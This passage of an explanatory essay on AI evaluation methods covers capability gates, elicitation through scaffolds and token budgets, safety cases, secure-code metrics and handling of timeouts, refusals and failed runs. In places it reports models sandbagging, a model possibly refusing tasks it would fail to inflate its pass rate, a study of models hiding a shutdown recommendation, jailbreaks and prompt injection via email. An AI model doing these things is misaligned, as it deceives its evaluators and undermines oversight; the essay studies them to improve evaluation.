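However, stopping early makes the gate score a poor estimate of ability. An agent that passes the 5% version after eight tasks scores 100%, and one that passes after 20 tasks scores 70%, even if both have a true success rate of 60%.

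### Simon's two-stage design

Cancer researchers have studied this problem closely because their early trials are so small. They usually count a patient as responding to a drug if the tumour shrinks. One version of Richard Simon's two-stage design, mentioned earlier, is meant to distinguish a drug with a 10% response rate, which isn't worth pursuing, from one with a 30% rate, which is. According to *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis*, such trials typically look for an improvement of 10 to 20 percentage points.

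The researchers treat 10 patients and stop if none or only one responds. Otherwise they treat 19 more, and the drug needs at least six responses among all 29 patients. A drug with a true response rate of 30% fails at the first stage with probability

0.7^10 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 0.028 + 0.121 ≈ 0.15

The researchers drop 15% of good drugs after only 10 patients. The whole design misses about 19% of them, so roughly three quarters of the misses happen at this first gate.

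This is typical of Simon's "optimal" designs, which are meant to give bad drugs to as few patients as possible. Kim and Schell (2019), in *Modified Simon’s minimax and optimal two-stage designs*, looked at 31 of these designs with an overall miss rate of up to 20%. In 29 of them, more than 10% of good drugs failed at the first stage. A slightly larger first stage often fixes this with few extra patients. In one case, Simon's design treats 6 of 27 patients in the first stage and drops 11.4% of good drugs there, while Kim and Schell's version treats 11 of 28 and drops 9%.

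Drugs that pass the first stage tend to look more effective than they are. A drug with a true response rate of 10% passes 26% of the time. Passing requires at least two responses, so the drug averages 2.3 out of 10, or 23%, in the trials that continue. Anyone who looked only at those trials would think the drug worked more than twice as often as it does. A drug with a true rate of 30% is less affected, and averages 34% when it passes.

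Continuing the trial reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If a drug with a true response rate of 10% passes the first stage and 19 more patients take it, the average response rate over all 29 patients is still about 15%. When we include the trials that stopped, the average measured rate is too low, at about 8%, because an unlucky first stage ends the trial before better results can make up for it. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* (Porcher and Desseaux, 2012) compares several corrections. For trials that continue, the simplest unbiased estimate is the response rate in the second stage alone, since those patients had no influence on whether the trial continued. A more precise method also uses the first-stage results, after adjusting them.

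AI gates inflate scores in the same way. An agent with a true success rate of 45% that passes the 20-task gate scores about 56% on average, so it appears to pass comfortably when it should have failed. An airline that picks an agent by its gate score will tend to get worse performance than it expected. Evaluators can avoid this by retesting passing agents on new tasks and reporting only the new score.

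### Why a gate score is a lower bound

Adding tasks makes an agent less likely to fail a gate through bad luck, but it doesn't help if the score is low for another reason. Suppose an agent can solve 55% of tasks with good tools but only 45% with the ones the evaluators gave it. It has a 41% chance of passing a 20-task gate but only a 3% chance of passing a 400-task gate, so the larger gate will almost always turn away an agent that should have been tested.

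A system that fails a task may still be able to do it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. It cites GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug, in a hacking benchmark. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several. Scores can also be too high, for example if a model saw the answers during training, but scores that are too low matter more at a safety gate.

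Elicitation is the work of bringing out a system's full ability. Much of it concerns the scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent and determines when it plans, uses tools and checks its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files, with three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software bug, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so planning and checking may not explain the whole gap. But even a 14-point difference could easily determine whether a model passes a gate.

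Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across scaffolds on the harder tasks, but Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than the weaker Anthropic models did. So evaluators can't assume this problem will go away as models improve.

Starace also cites a large study by Gringras, which found that scaffolds had little effect on safety scores when the test format stayed the same. If that holds generally, a bad scaffold could keep a model from getting a safety test even though the scaffold would have had little effect on the result.

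The amount of compute a model can use while it works also matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared typical token budgets with much larger ones. They let models submit answers repeatedly and averaged the gains over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
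|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A small budget could therefore explain a low score on Humanity's Last Exam, but probably not one on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any of a model's submissions was right, which overstates the model's usefulness to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker knows when a break-in has worked.

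Hacking is also where the budget seems to matter most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, that length rises from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best models when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the tasks that would show the most ability. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

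Attackers can afford such budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks in that study were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A gate that required a 20% success rate would turn that model away at the lower limit and admit it for testing at the higher one.

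Evaluators can improve prompts, scaffolds and budgets without changing the model. They can also train it further on the dangerous task, usually by showing it correct solutions. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* lists this training as one of the two common kinds of elicitation. Training on correct solutions can recover hidden ability from only a few examples, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). But evaluators can only train on solutions they have, so an intelligence agency with a private collection of software flaws might get more out of the same model. A model may also underperform on purpose, which makes its score even weaker evidence of what it can't do.

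### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 2% sounds like failure. If the attempts are independent, though, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

This matters whenever someone can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, by a company that tests models for hacking ability, recommends reporting the cost of a success as well as the success rate. On a challenge that involved a badly used encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost

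$3.81 / 0.017 ≈ $224

On a harder challenge that involved moving through a network, the model succeeded in about 4% of runs, at a cost of $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either amount, but the model fails both challenges by any ordinary pass mark.

Never succeeding is better evidence of inability, but a model can fail many times and still be capable of success. A model with a true success rate of 3% will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, and it will still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after $2.

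The 87% figure holds only if every attempt has the same 2% chance of success. Suppose a model solves two of 100 tasks every time and never solves the other 98. Its average success rate is also 2%, but after a hundred attempts at each task it would still have solved only 2% of them. Evaluators can distinguish these cases only by running the same task many times.

Attempts also aren't independent when a model learns what went wrong. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised their success rate by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right and by 9 points when they weren't. Feedback doesn't always help, because models sometimes ignore it or break something that worked before. *Seq@K* (2026) proposes measuring success within a fixed number of attempts with feedback, and recommends this measure for choosing a model that will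 get feedback in use.

Some attackers can't retry freely. If a spy agency is trying to get into one closely watched computer, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the way in. Irregular accepts that the success rate per attempt matters more than cost in such cases. A gate designed around that kind of attacker could reasonably count only the first few attempts, while one designed around criminals who target thousands of companies should allow hundreds.

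### Refusal or inability

Refusals can lower a capability score a lot, as we saw earlier. A model that scores low for this reason may still be dangerous, because someone could get past the refusals with a jailbreak or a little extra training.

Safety training can hide a model's abilities, but even attackers with few resources may be able to reach them. Developers therefore test a "low-refusal" version of the model, with its safety restrictions reduced. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes this as a common good practice. Some developers also train this version further on the abilities they are worried about.

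But a test without safeguards can't show whether the released model will help a criminal. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test models both with and without safeguards and publish both sets of results. They illustrated this on four models that were already fairly old. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests.

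OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have made them look about equally risky. o1 refused about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a refusal test alone would not have shown that o1 knew more. That extra knowledge would matter if someone stole o1 and removed its safeguards.

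A capability gate should therefore use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the later security test should use the version that people will get. If evaluators use the safeguarded version for both, a model that refuses everything will fail the gate, and nobody will test how easily its refusals can be bypassed.

### Inability arguments

Companies' capability thresholds depend on inability arguments, as we saw with Google. In 2024, developers relied mainly on such arguments to show that their models were safe, and two papers set out the reasoning in detail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) sketched a case in which a developer lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and shows that the model has none of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) applied this approach to hacking. Its main example was a model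 that might let someone with no technical training attack a country's critical infrastructure as well as a trainee security specialist could.

The template's conclusion holds only if several things are true:

- The developer has found the easiest ways to cause serious harm with the model.
- The test tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks, so a model that fails them would fail at the real thing too.
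- The pass mark is right, which requires knowing how well people of different skill levels do without the model.
- The tests cover the ways people would use the model, both as an adviser and as an agent that acts by itself.
- The evaluators brought out as much ability as the attackers in question could.
- If a new kind of attack appears, the developer will notice and respond before it does serious damage.

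Goemans and colleagues listed ways each part of their template might fail and didn't claim that the template guaranteed safety. They also avoided numerical limits on risk, because nobody could measure such risks reliably. Buhl and colleagues' sketch included an illustrative limit, a chance of less than one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A few hundred test tasks can't come close to establishing a probability that small without relying heavily on the other assumptions.

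Later models have put the most strain on the test tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggested capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a hacker has to find a hidden piece of text. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving the longest tasks in AISI's suite of these challenges nearly 100% of the time, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. A developer can't use a test that its model passes to argue that the model is incapable. Evaluators would have to build harder tests to find the limit of the model's ability, and that limit might be well beyond what an attacker needs.

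The assumption about elicitation is also doubtful, because newer models gain more from large token budgets. In 2024, a developer could reasonably hope that a model stuck after 2 million tokens would still be stuck with a larger budget. Given AISI's results, that is no longer a reasonable hope for hacking, though it may still be for tasks like HealthBench.

Goemans and colleagues themselves pointed out that responding in time was doubtful for models with downloadable weights, and that a company has strong financial reasons not to withdraw even a model it controls.

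The argument is still useful for weak models. If a small model fails easy hacking tasks even after further training, with good tools and a large budget, it probably can't carry out a sophisticated attack, though some harms need much less skill. Developers often take a shortcut and compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum considers this usually enough for models well behind the frontier. But if the older model was judged safe after a test with poor tools and a small budget, any mistake in that result carries over to every model that passes by comparison with it.

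### When a failed result expires

A failed gate result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because someone may publish a better scaffold a month later and show that the model could have succeeded. The Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation methods often improve quickly after a release, and suggests either leaving a margin for those improvements or treating results as valid for a limited time.

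Buhl and colleagues included both ideas in their sketch. The developer in the sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolds, and for extra training up to a set share of the original training compute. Once either allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new safety case. This is better than a fixed expiry date alone, because a model can change a lot in a week of training.

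For an agent that failed a capability gate, these are the main events that should prompt a new test:

| What changed | Why the old result may be wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent gets new tools or a better scaffold | It may now complete tasks that it used to abandon |
| Someone fine-tunes the model | Training can add abilities or bring out ones that were already there |
| Running the model becomes cheaper | Attackers can afford more attempts and longer runs |
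| The developer switches to a new model | The result describes a different system |
| People start using the agent for something else | The gate never measured the new task |

Falling computing prices are easy to overlook because the model and its success rate stay the same. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. An evaluator who had judged the attack too expensive for ordinary criminals would then be wrong, even if there had been no new research into hacking. Reporting the number of tokens as well as the price lets readers update the cost themselves.

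A new model should prompt a retest even if the old one passed. Newer models are better on average, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

The clearest case is a system that is put to a new use, because its old score may have nothing to do with that use. Suppose an airline rejects an agent because it can complete only 30% of bookings, and then uses it to sort customers' email. The agent may do that job well, but it has never had a security test, and any of the strangers' messages it reads could contain a prompt injection.

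## What changes when security is scored only on outputs that work?

AI-written code is the best-studied case of a gate on single outputs, because many benchmarks test both whether each program works and whether it is secure. The same model can come out ahead or behind on security depending on how the benchmark counts its broken programs.

Suppose two models each write 100 programs for the same set of tasks.

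| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 40 | 14 |
| Working but insecure | 40 | 6 |
| Not working | 20 | 80 |

If reviewers check only the programs that work, B has the higher security rate (the conditional rate), with 14 of its 20 working programs secure (70%), compared with 40 of A's 80 (50%). If they count all 100 programs from each, A has the higher rate of programs that both work and are secure (the joint rate), at 40% to B's 14%. But B also produces only 6 insecure programs that work, compared with A's 40.

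The conditional rate is useful to a developer who has a working program and wants to know whether it is safe to put online. The joint rate is useful to someone choosing a model who wants to know how often a request will produce something usable. The number of working insecure programs matters most to whoever defends a company's websites if staff deploy everything that runs.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) argues that researchers should optimize the joint rate, since extra security is little use if the code stops working. That is a good reason not to optimize security alone. But the joint rate treats a program that won't start and a program that leaks every customer's password as equally bad. Suppose a secure working program is worth v to a company and an insecure one costs it h. Then A is the better choice only if

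40v − 40h > 14v − 6h, or h < 26v / 34 ≈ 0.76v

So B is better once an insecure program costs more than about three quarters of what a secure one is worth. A single password leak could easily cost far more than that. If the company finds and fixes the holes before launch, h is small and A is better.

### The four published measures

Models give different answers to the same request, so evaluators often ask for several programs per task. Let n be the number of programs a model writes for a task, c the number that work, s the number that are secure, and b the number that are both. If someone picks k of the n programs at random, the chance that at least one works is

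pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) again counts combinations, so the fraction is the chance that all k are broken. Evaluators average the result over all tasks. The other measures use the same idea with different counts.

| What it measures | Common name | Formula for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Working | pass@k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) |
| Secure | secure@k | 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k) |
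| Working and secure | secure-pass@k | 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k) |
| Secure given working | secure@k_pass | 1 − C(c − b, k) / C(c, k) |

The last two come from *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which also introduced the CodeGuard+ benchmark. When k is 1, the four formulas are c/n, s/n, b/n and b/c.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task, of which 5 work, 6 are secure and 3 are both. A program drawn at random has a 50% chance of working, a 60% chance of being secure and a 30% chance of being both. A program drawn from only the working ones has a 60% chance of being secure. With three different programs drawn, the chances of getting at least one such program are 92%, 97%, 71% and 100%, respectively. The last figure is 100% because only two of the five working programs are insecure, so any three must include a secure one. A developer who picks one working program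 at random still has a 40% chance of getting an insecure one.

Scoring "at least one of k" makes sense when measuring whether code works, because a developer can run all k programs and keep one that passes. It's too generous for security unless the developer can also tell which program is secure. Most developers can't, so k = 1 is usually the right figure for security.

Metric names aren't consistent across papers either. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses secure@k for the chance that at least one of k programs is secure. *SALLM* (2023) uses it for the share of tasks on which all k programs are secure. If each program independently has a 60% chance of being secure, secure@5 is 99% by *DUALGAUGE*'s definition and 8% by *SALLM*'s.

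*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) specifies that the same program must pass both the functionality and security tests to count toward the joint measure. A model that writes one working program with a vulnerability and one secure program that doesn't work has produced no usable program.

Some researchers use a weaker gate and score security on every program that compiles, meaning it can be translated into a form the computer can run. *DeepGuard* (2026) objects to an older measure of this kind because it can reward code that is secure but trivial or wrong. Scoring every program that compiles can also hide a drop in working code. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting models to write safer code on CWEval, a benchmark with 119 tasks. One method, SecGuide, which gives the model security guidelines, raised the security score of Gemini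 2.5 Flash-Lite from 49% to 70%, but the joint rate fell from 43% to 29%. The number of programs that didn't compile rose from 9 to 39, and the security score excluded all of them.

### When no program works

If none of the programs for a task works, the conditional rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so researchers have to decide how to handle the task.

*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) and *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) score a task with no working programs as zero. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) defines the security rate over working programs only, so such a task drops out. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) also divides by the number of working programs. Patir and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting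 the working, secure and joint rates but not the conditional rate.

Leaving out tasks with no working programs can give a very different security rate from scoring them as zero. Suppose a model writes working programs for 8 of 10 tasks, and 75% of the working programs for each task are secure. Leaving out the other two tasks gives a conditional rate of 75%, while scoring them as zero gives 60%. The zeros make the model look less secure, but they only show that it couldn't do those two tasks.

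With only one program per task, scoring broken programs as zero makes the conditional rate equal to the joint rate. In Gadey and colleagues' results, the two rates are close even with five programs per task. For Gemma3-27B, an open model, 83.8% of programs worked and 55.5% both worked and were secure. Dividing the joint rate by the working rate gives 66%, but the reported conditional rate is 56.8%. Part of the gap comes from averaging over tasks instead of programs, but the zeros probably explain most of it.

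Readers can't always rely on a paper's stated rule. Wang and colleagues' formula scores tasks with no working programs as zero, but the conditional rates in their main results match the joint rate divided by the working rate to within rounding. Most papers publish both of these rates, so the safest way to compare papers is to do that division. It gives every working program equal weight and needs no rule for tasks where nothing works.

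### Results for recent models

*BaxBench* (Vero, 2025) tested models by having them write the server side of web applications and then attacking the results. It reported that OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, wrote correct code for 62% of tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs.

Patir and colleagues tested newer models on 307 tasks, each described only in ordinary language. Each model or agent wrote one program per task. The table gives their results for Python. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. Codex and OpenHands are scaffolds, and both ran GPT-5.4.

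| System | Working | Working and secure | Secure given working | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 46.7% | 24.3% | 52% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 14.8% | 38% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.9% | 10.2% | 30% | 23.7% |
| OpenHands | 27.3% | 9.5% | 35% | 17.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 6.5% | 37% | 11.3% |

Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are probably too low for the best systems of December 2026, but they still show how much the choice of measure matters. Haiku does better than the larger Opus on the conditional rate but worse on the joint rate, just as B did against A. Fewer than 60 of Haiku's programs worked, so its lead on the conditional rate could easily be chance. The two models also completed different sets of tasks, so this comparison has the truncation-by-death problem too.

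Wang and colleagues' results for StarCoder2-3B, a small open coding model, show a clearer reversal. They had it write 100 programs for each of 17 tasks, with and without DeepGuard, which steers a model towards secure code as it writes.

| | Working | Working and secure | Secure given working | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without DeepGuard | 89.4% | 61.2% | 68.5% | 28.2% |
| With DeepGuard | 60.0% | 59.5% | 99.2% | 0.5% |

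With DeepGuard, the model's insecure working programs nearly disappeared, and it lost almost none of its usable output. A company that deploys whatever runs would be much better off with DeepGuard here, even though the joint rate makes it look slightly harmful.

A high conditional rate can also come with a much bigger drawback. Gadey and colleagues compare several methods on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, taking some of the figures from an earlier study. INDICT has AI critics review the code for safety and usefulness. Their own method, SEEK, looks up relevant security flaws before the model writes anything.

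| Method | Working | Working and secure | Secure given working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 61.3% | 72% |
| INDICT | 48.1% | 40.4% | 84% |
| SEEK | 81.7% | 69.6% | 85% |

INDICT and SEEK have almost the same conditional rate, but a developer would get a usable program 40% of the time with INDICT and 70% of the time with SEEK. Yu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, an older model, show a similar pattern on CWEval. Among working programs, 91% were secure with INDICT and 88% with their own method, MACGen, but the joint rate was 56% for INDICT and 71% for MACGen.

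*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* ran BaxBench again in October 2026, with 28 applications per run. When a model got no security instructions, 26 applications worked and 17 of those were secure, for a conditional rate of 65% (among working applications) and a joint rate of 61% (among all 28). In a separate run, an agent received specific security requirements, and 19 applications worked, of which 16 were secure. The conditional rate was higher, at 84%, but the joint rate was slightly lower, at 57%. The two runs also used different web frameworks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the requirements.

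That benchmark also has a missing-data problem. An application counts as secure if no attack succeeds, so an application can count as secure even if its security tests never finished. In the run without security instructions, the security tests didn't finish for 5 applications. Only 2 of the 28 applications didn't work, so at least 3 of those 5 worked. If 3 of the working applications counted as secure had vulnerabilities that the unfinished tests would have found, the conditional rate would drop from 65% to 54%.

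### Is broken code secure?

It makes sense to ignore broken programs because a program that does nothing is trivially secure. If such programs counted in full, a model could get a perfect security score by writing empty files. Liang and colleagues point out that a program that always returns the same value, or leaves out the requested operation, may never reach the step that an attacker could exploit.

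Most broken programs aren't empty, though. Patir and colleagues examined 15 programs that had failed their ordinary tests and found that 14 failed because of the form of their output, not the underlying calculation. For example, some put an unexpected wrapper around the answer or gave the wrong type of error message. A developer could fix many of these programs in a few minutes, so any security holes in them still matter.

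The published rates let us estimate how secure the broken programs are. If W is the working rate, S the secure rate and J the joint rate, then

secure share of broken programs = (S − J) / (1 − W)

For GPT-5 in Python, this is (34.5 − 14.8) / (100 − 38.6), or 32%.

| System | Benchmark | Secure among working | Secure among broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | DualGauge | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | DualGauge | 38% | 32% |
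| Claude Opus 4.7 | DualGauge | 30% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DualGauge | 37% | 15% |
| Gemma3-27B | CodeGuard+ | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | CodeGuard+ | 72% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | CodeGuard+ | 69% | 73% |

In six of the seven rows, the broken programs were less secure than the working ones. This doesn't show that breaking a program makes it less secure, because broken programs tend to come from harder tasks. A program that won't start may also fail every DualGauge test, including the security ones. This is less of a problem for CodeGuard+, which checks the source code for flaws without running it. Still, a large share of the broken programs were insecure.

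A model writes more code that is secure but doesn't work when someone pushes it towards security. Without any special method, GPT-4o wrote 19 programs on CWEval that compiled but didn't work, and only 2 of them were secure. With INDICT, it wrote 40 such programs, and 19 were secure. These counts follow from the percentages that Yu and colleagues report. A score that measures only security would count those 19 in INDICT's favor, so checking that code works matters most when evaluators compare security methods.

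Even a program that passes both kinds of test may have a security flaw. Liang and colleagues showed models some of the tests and hid others that used different forms of the same attacks. Some programs that passed every visible test still failed the hidden ones. In all these tables, "secure" means that a program passed a particular set of checks.

### Timeouts and empty answers

Broken programs at least appear in the results, where readers can count them. Runs that end without an answer often disappear altogether.

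In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 255 puzzles, such as riddles and ciphers, and stopped any call that took longer than 10 minutes. They scored each model only on the puzzles it answered. They later reran some of the unanswered puzzles and recovered 12 answers from Kimi K3 and 26 from Grok 4.7. Kimi's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.9%, and Grok's from 55.0% to 50.6%.

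These percentages imply that Kimi got about 3 of its 12 recovered puzzles right, and Grok about 4 of its 26. Both models did far worse on these puzzles than on the ones they had finished the first time. Sharma and colleagues conclude that models time out on the puzzles that are hardest for them, so dropping timeouts inflates slow models' scores.

Even after the reruns, Kimi had no result for 26 puzzles and Grok had none for 20. If all of those were wrong, Kimi's score would be 56%, and if all were right, it would be 67%. Grok's range is 47% to 55%. (Their headline scores are 60.7% and 51.1%, which use revised reference answers and still leave out the missing puzzles.)

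Which figure to report depends on what people want to know. If they want to know how many puzzles a model can solve in 10 minutes, every timeout counts as a failure and the bottom of the range is the right figure. If they want to know what the model could solve with more time, evaluators should raise the limit. Dropping the timeouts is rarely useful, because it only measures how well a model does on puzzles it can finish quickly.

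Comparing models only on puzzles that all of them finished is fairer, but it discards a lot of data. No model was missing results for more than 26 of the 255 puzzles, yet only 193 puzzles had results from all nine models. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model, scored 76.7% on those 193 and 74.8% on all the puzzles it answered, so the shared set was also slightly easier for it.

A token limit can affect one family of models much more than another. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) gave Qwen and DeepSeek models the same mathematics questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Qwen's models ran out of tokens before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 cases (11%), and DeepSeek's in 5 of 300 (2%). When the limit was raised to 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek's models gave a final answer in all five of those cases, and three were correct. If evaluators dropped the unfinished answers,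 they would remove many more of Qwen's failures than DeepSeek's.

Yang and Hou also show that rechecking only some of the results can reverse a ranking. An automatic checker had rejected 75 of DeepSeek's answers and 77 of Qwen's at the lower limit, including unfinished ones. AI judges then reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's but only 24 of Qwen's. DeepSeek trailed by 7.9 points before the review and led by 6.9 after the judges restored answers they unanimously considered correct. Some of DeepSeek's gain was surely deserved, but the judges could also restore many more of its answers than of Qwen's.

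### Refusals

Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) used *BioSecBench-Surveillance* to test how well agents analyse genetic data to detect and track disease outbreaks. They ran 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks, three times each. They left refusals out of the pass rate but counted timeouts as wrong answers. They reasoned that experts using the right methods finish well within the six-hour limit, so an agent that runs out of time has probably made a mistake.

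GPT-5.5 with Codex tied for first place at 50.2% with Claude Opus 4.8, which used a scaffold called PI. But the Opus score covers only 83 of the 100 tasks. If the other 17 counted as failures, Opus would score about 42%. The lower figure would be better for a health agency that needs all the tasks done, while 50.2% is closer to a measure of skill.

OpenAI's models refused 27–29% of tasks under the PI scaffold but only 8–9% of the same tasks under the Codex scaffold, while xAI's models never refused. The scores therefore cover different sets of tasks, and the models that refuse most have the fewest results.

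Bhasin and colleagues warn that a model could raise its score by declining the tasks it is most likely to fail. A model that can do 50 of 100 tasks and refuses 30 of the others would score 50 out of 70, or 71%, instead of 50%. They saw no sign of this in the models they tested, but a developer could train a model to do it, or the behavior could emerge by accident if training rewarded a high pass rate.

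In a security test, leaving out refusals has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of 200 runs under attack. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, as Bhasin and colleagues also do, lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

### Failed runs

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the system. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, checked whether such failures could have biased a large study at AISI. They measured how often 23 models did things people wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. They collected 628,653 results, but about 6% of runs failed.

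Lost runs bias a result only if runs with one outcome are more likely to be lost than runs with the other. Järviniemi and colleagues considered two ways this could happen. First, a model's own action might crash the test environment, or a long answer might be more likely to cause an error. Second, random errors might affect long conversations more often, and models might be more likely to misbehave in those conversations.

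They then scanned the error messages. More than 95% came from outside the test environment, such as a failure to fetch the key that gives access to a model. The failures also seemed to come in bursts: for a short time every new run would fail, and then none would. This suggests that most of the failed runs stopped before the model had written anything, so its behaviour couldn't have affected which runs were lost.

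This is good evidence for the study's overall results. If up to 5% of the failures had some other cause, that would be about 2,000 runs. Models misbehaved in 21.1% of the completed runs, and counting all 2,000 as misbehaviour would raise that figure only to about 21.4%. The check is less reassuring for rare behaviour. Many models never misbehaved in some of the test environments, and the few runs lost there could have included occasional misbehaviour.

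Patir and colleagues had a harder case, because some of their failures depended on what the model wrote. Their AI agent ran each program and attributed any failure to the environment, the script that ran the program, or the code itself. It could repair the first two but not the code. The researchers then checked 120 failed C++ programs by hand. The model was at fault in 96 and the testing software in 2, while the other 22 failed because they needed a library (a package of ready-made code) that the evaluators hadn't installed.

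Dropping those 22 programs would be a mistake. A model that uses well-tested encryption libraries may write safer code than one that invents its own encryption, so removing its programs could make it look less secure. It is better to install the libraries and run the programs again. Patir and colleagues included the libraries in their released version, and they report that leaving out these failures barely changed the ranking of the models.

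A good rule is to ask whether the failure would have stopped any system at that moment, regardless of what the system had done. If so, it is an infrastructure failure, and evaluators can repeat the run, or drop it if they can't. If the failure depended on something the system did, they should count it as an outcome or fix the environment and repeat the run, but never drop the run.

| What happened | What evaluators should do |
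|---|---|
| The access key failed before the run began | Rerun it, or drop it |
| The model's provider went down for an hour and every run failed | Rerun them, or drop them |
| The program needed a library that wasn't there | Install the library and rerun |
| The agent's own command crashed the test environment | Count what it had done by then, and repair the environment |
| The system reached a time or cost limit | Count it as unfinished, and try a higher limit |
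| The model, or a filter in front of it, refused | Count it as a refusal |

The time of a failure is often the best clue to whether the system caused it, since a system's output can't have caused a failure that came before it. Evaluators can also check whether other systems failed at the same time. If the logs still don't show the cause, evaluators can publish the result under both the best and the worst assumption about the unclear runs.

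## Does a weak capability score mean that a system is safe?

A weak capability score is good evidence of safety from some harms but poor evidence of safety from others, depending on what each harm requires.

| What the harm requires | How it might happen with a booking agent |
|---|---|
| The ability that the gate measures | An attacker gets the agent to sell a $1 ticket |
| A different ability | An attacker gets it to search the airline's files for card numbers and send them out |
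| Only that the agent does what it's told | A hidden instruction in an email gets it to delete the day's bookings with one command |
| A mistake | Nobody attacks, but the agent cancels 200 bookings while trying to change one |

An agent's score on the booking gate helps predict whether it can sell the $1 ticket, because that sale takes the same steps as an ordinary booking. The score helps predict whether the agent can find the card numbers only if agents that are bad at booking are also bad at searching files. Deleting bookings takes one command and almost no skill, so the score is relevant there only if weak agents are easier or harder to fool. A low score is a warning that the agent may do harm by mistake, because it largely reflects how often the agent gets things wrong.

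The same harm can belong in a different row when the gate changes. For example, breaking into a company's network requires the ability that a hacking gate measures, but a booking gate doesn't measure that ability.

### Security through incompetence

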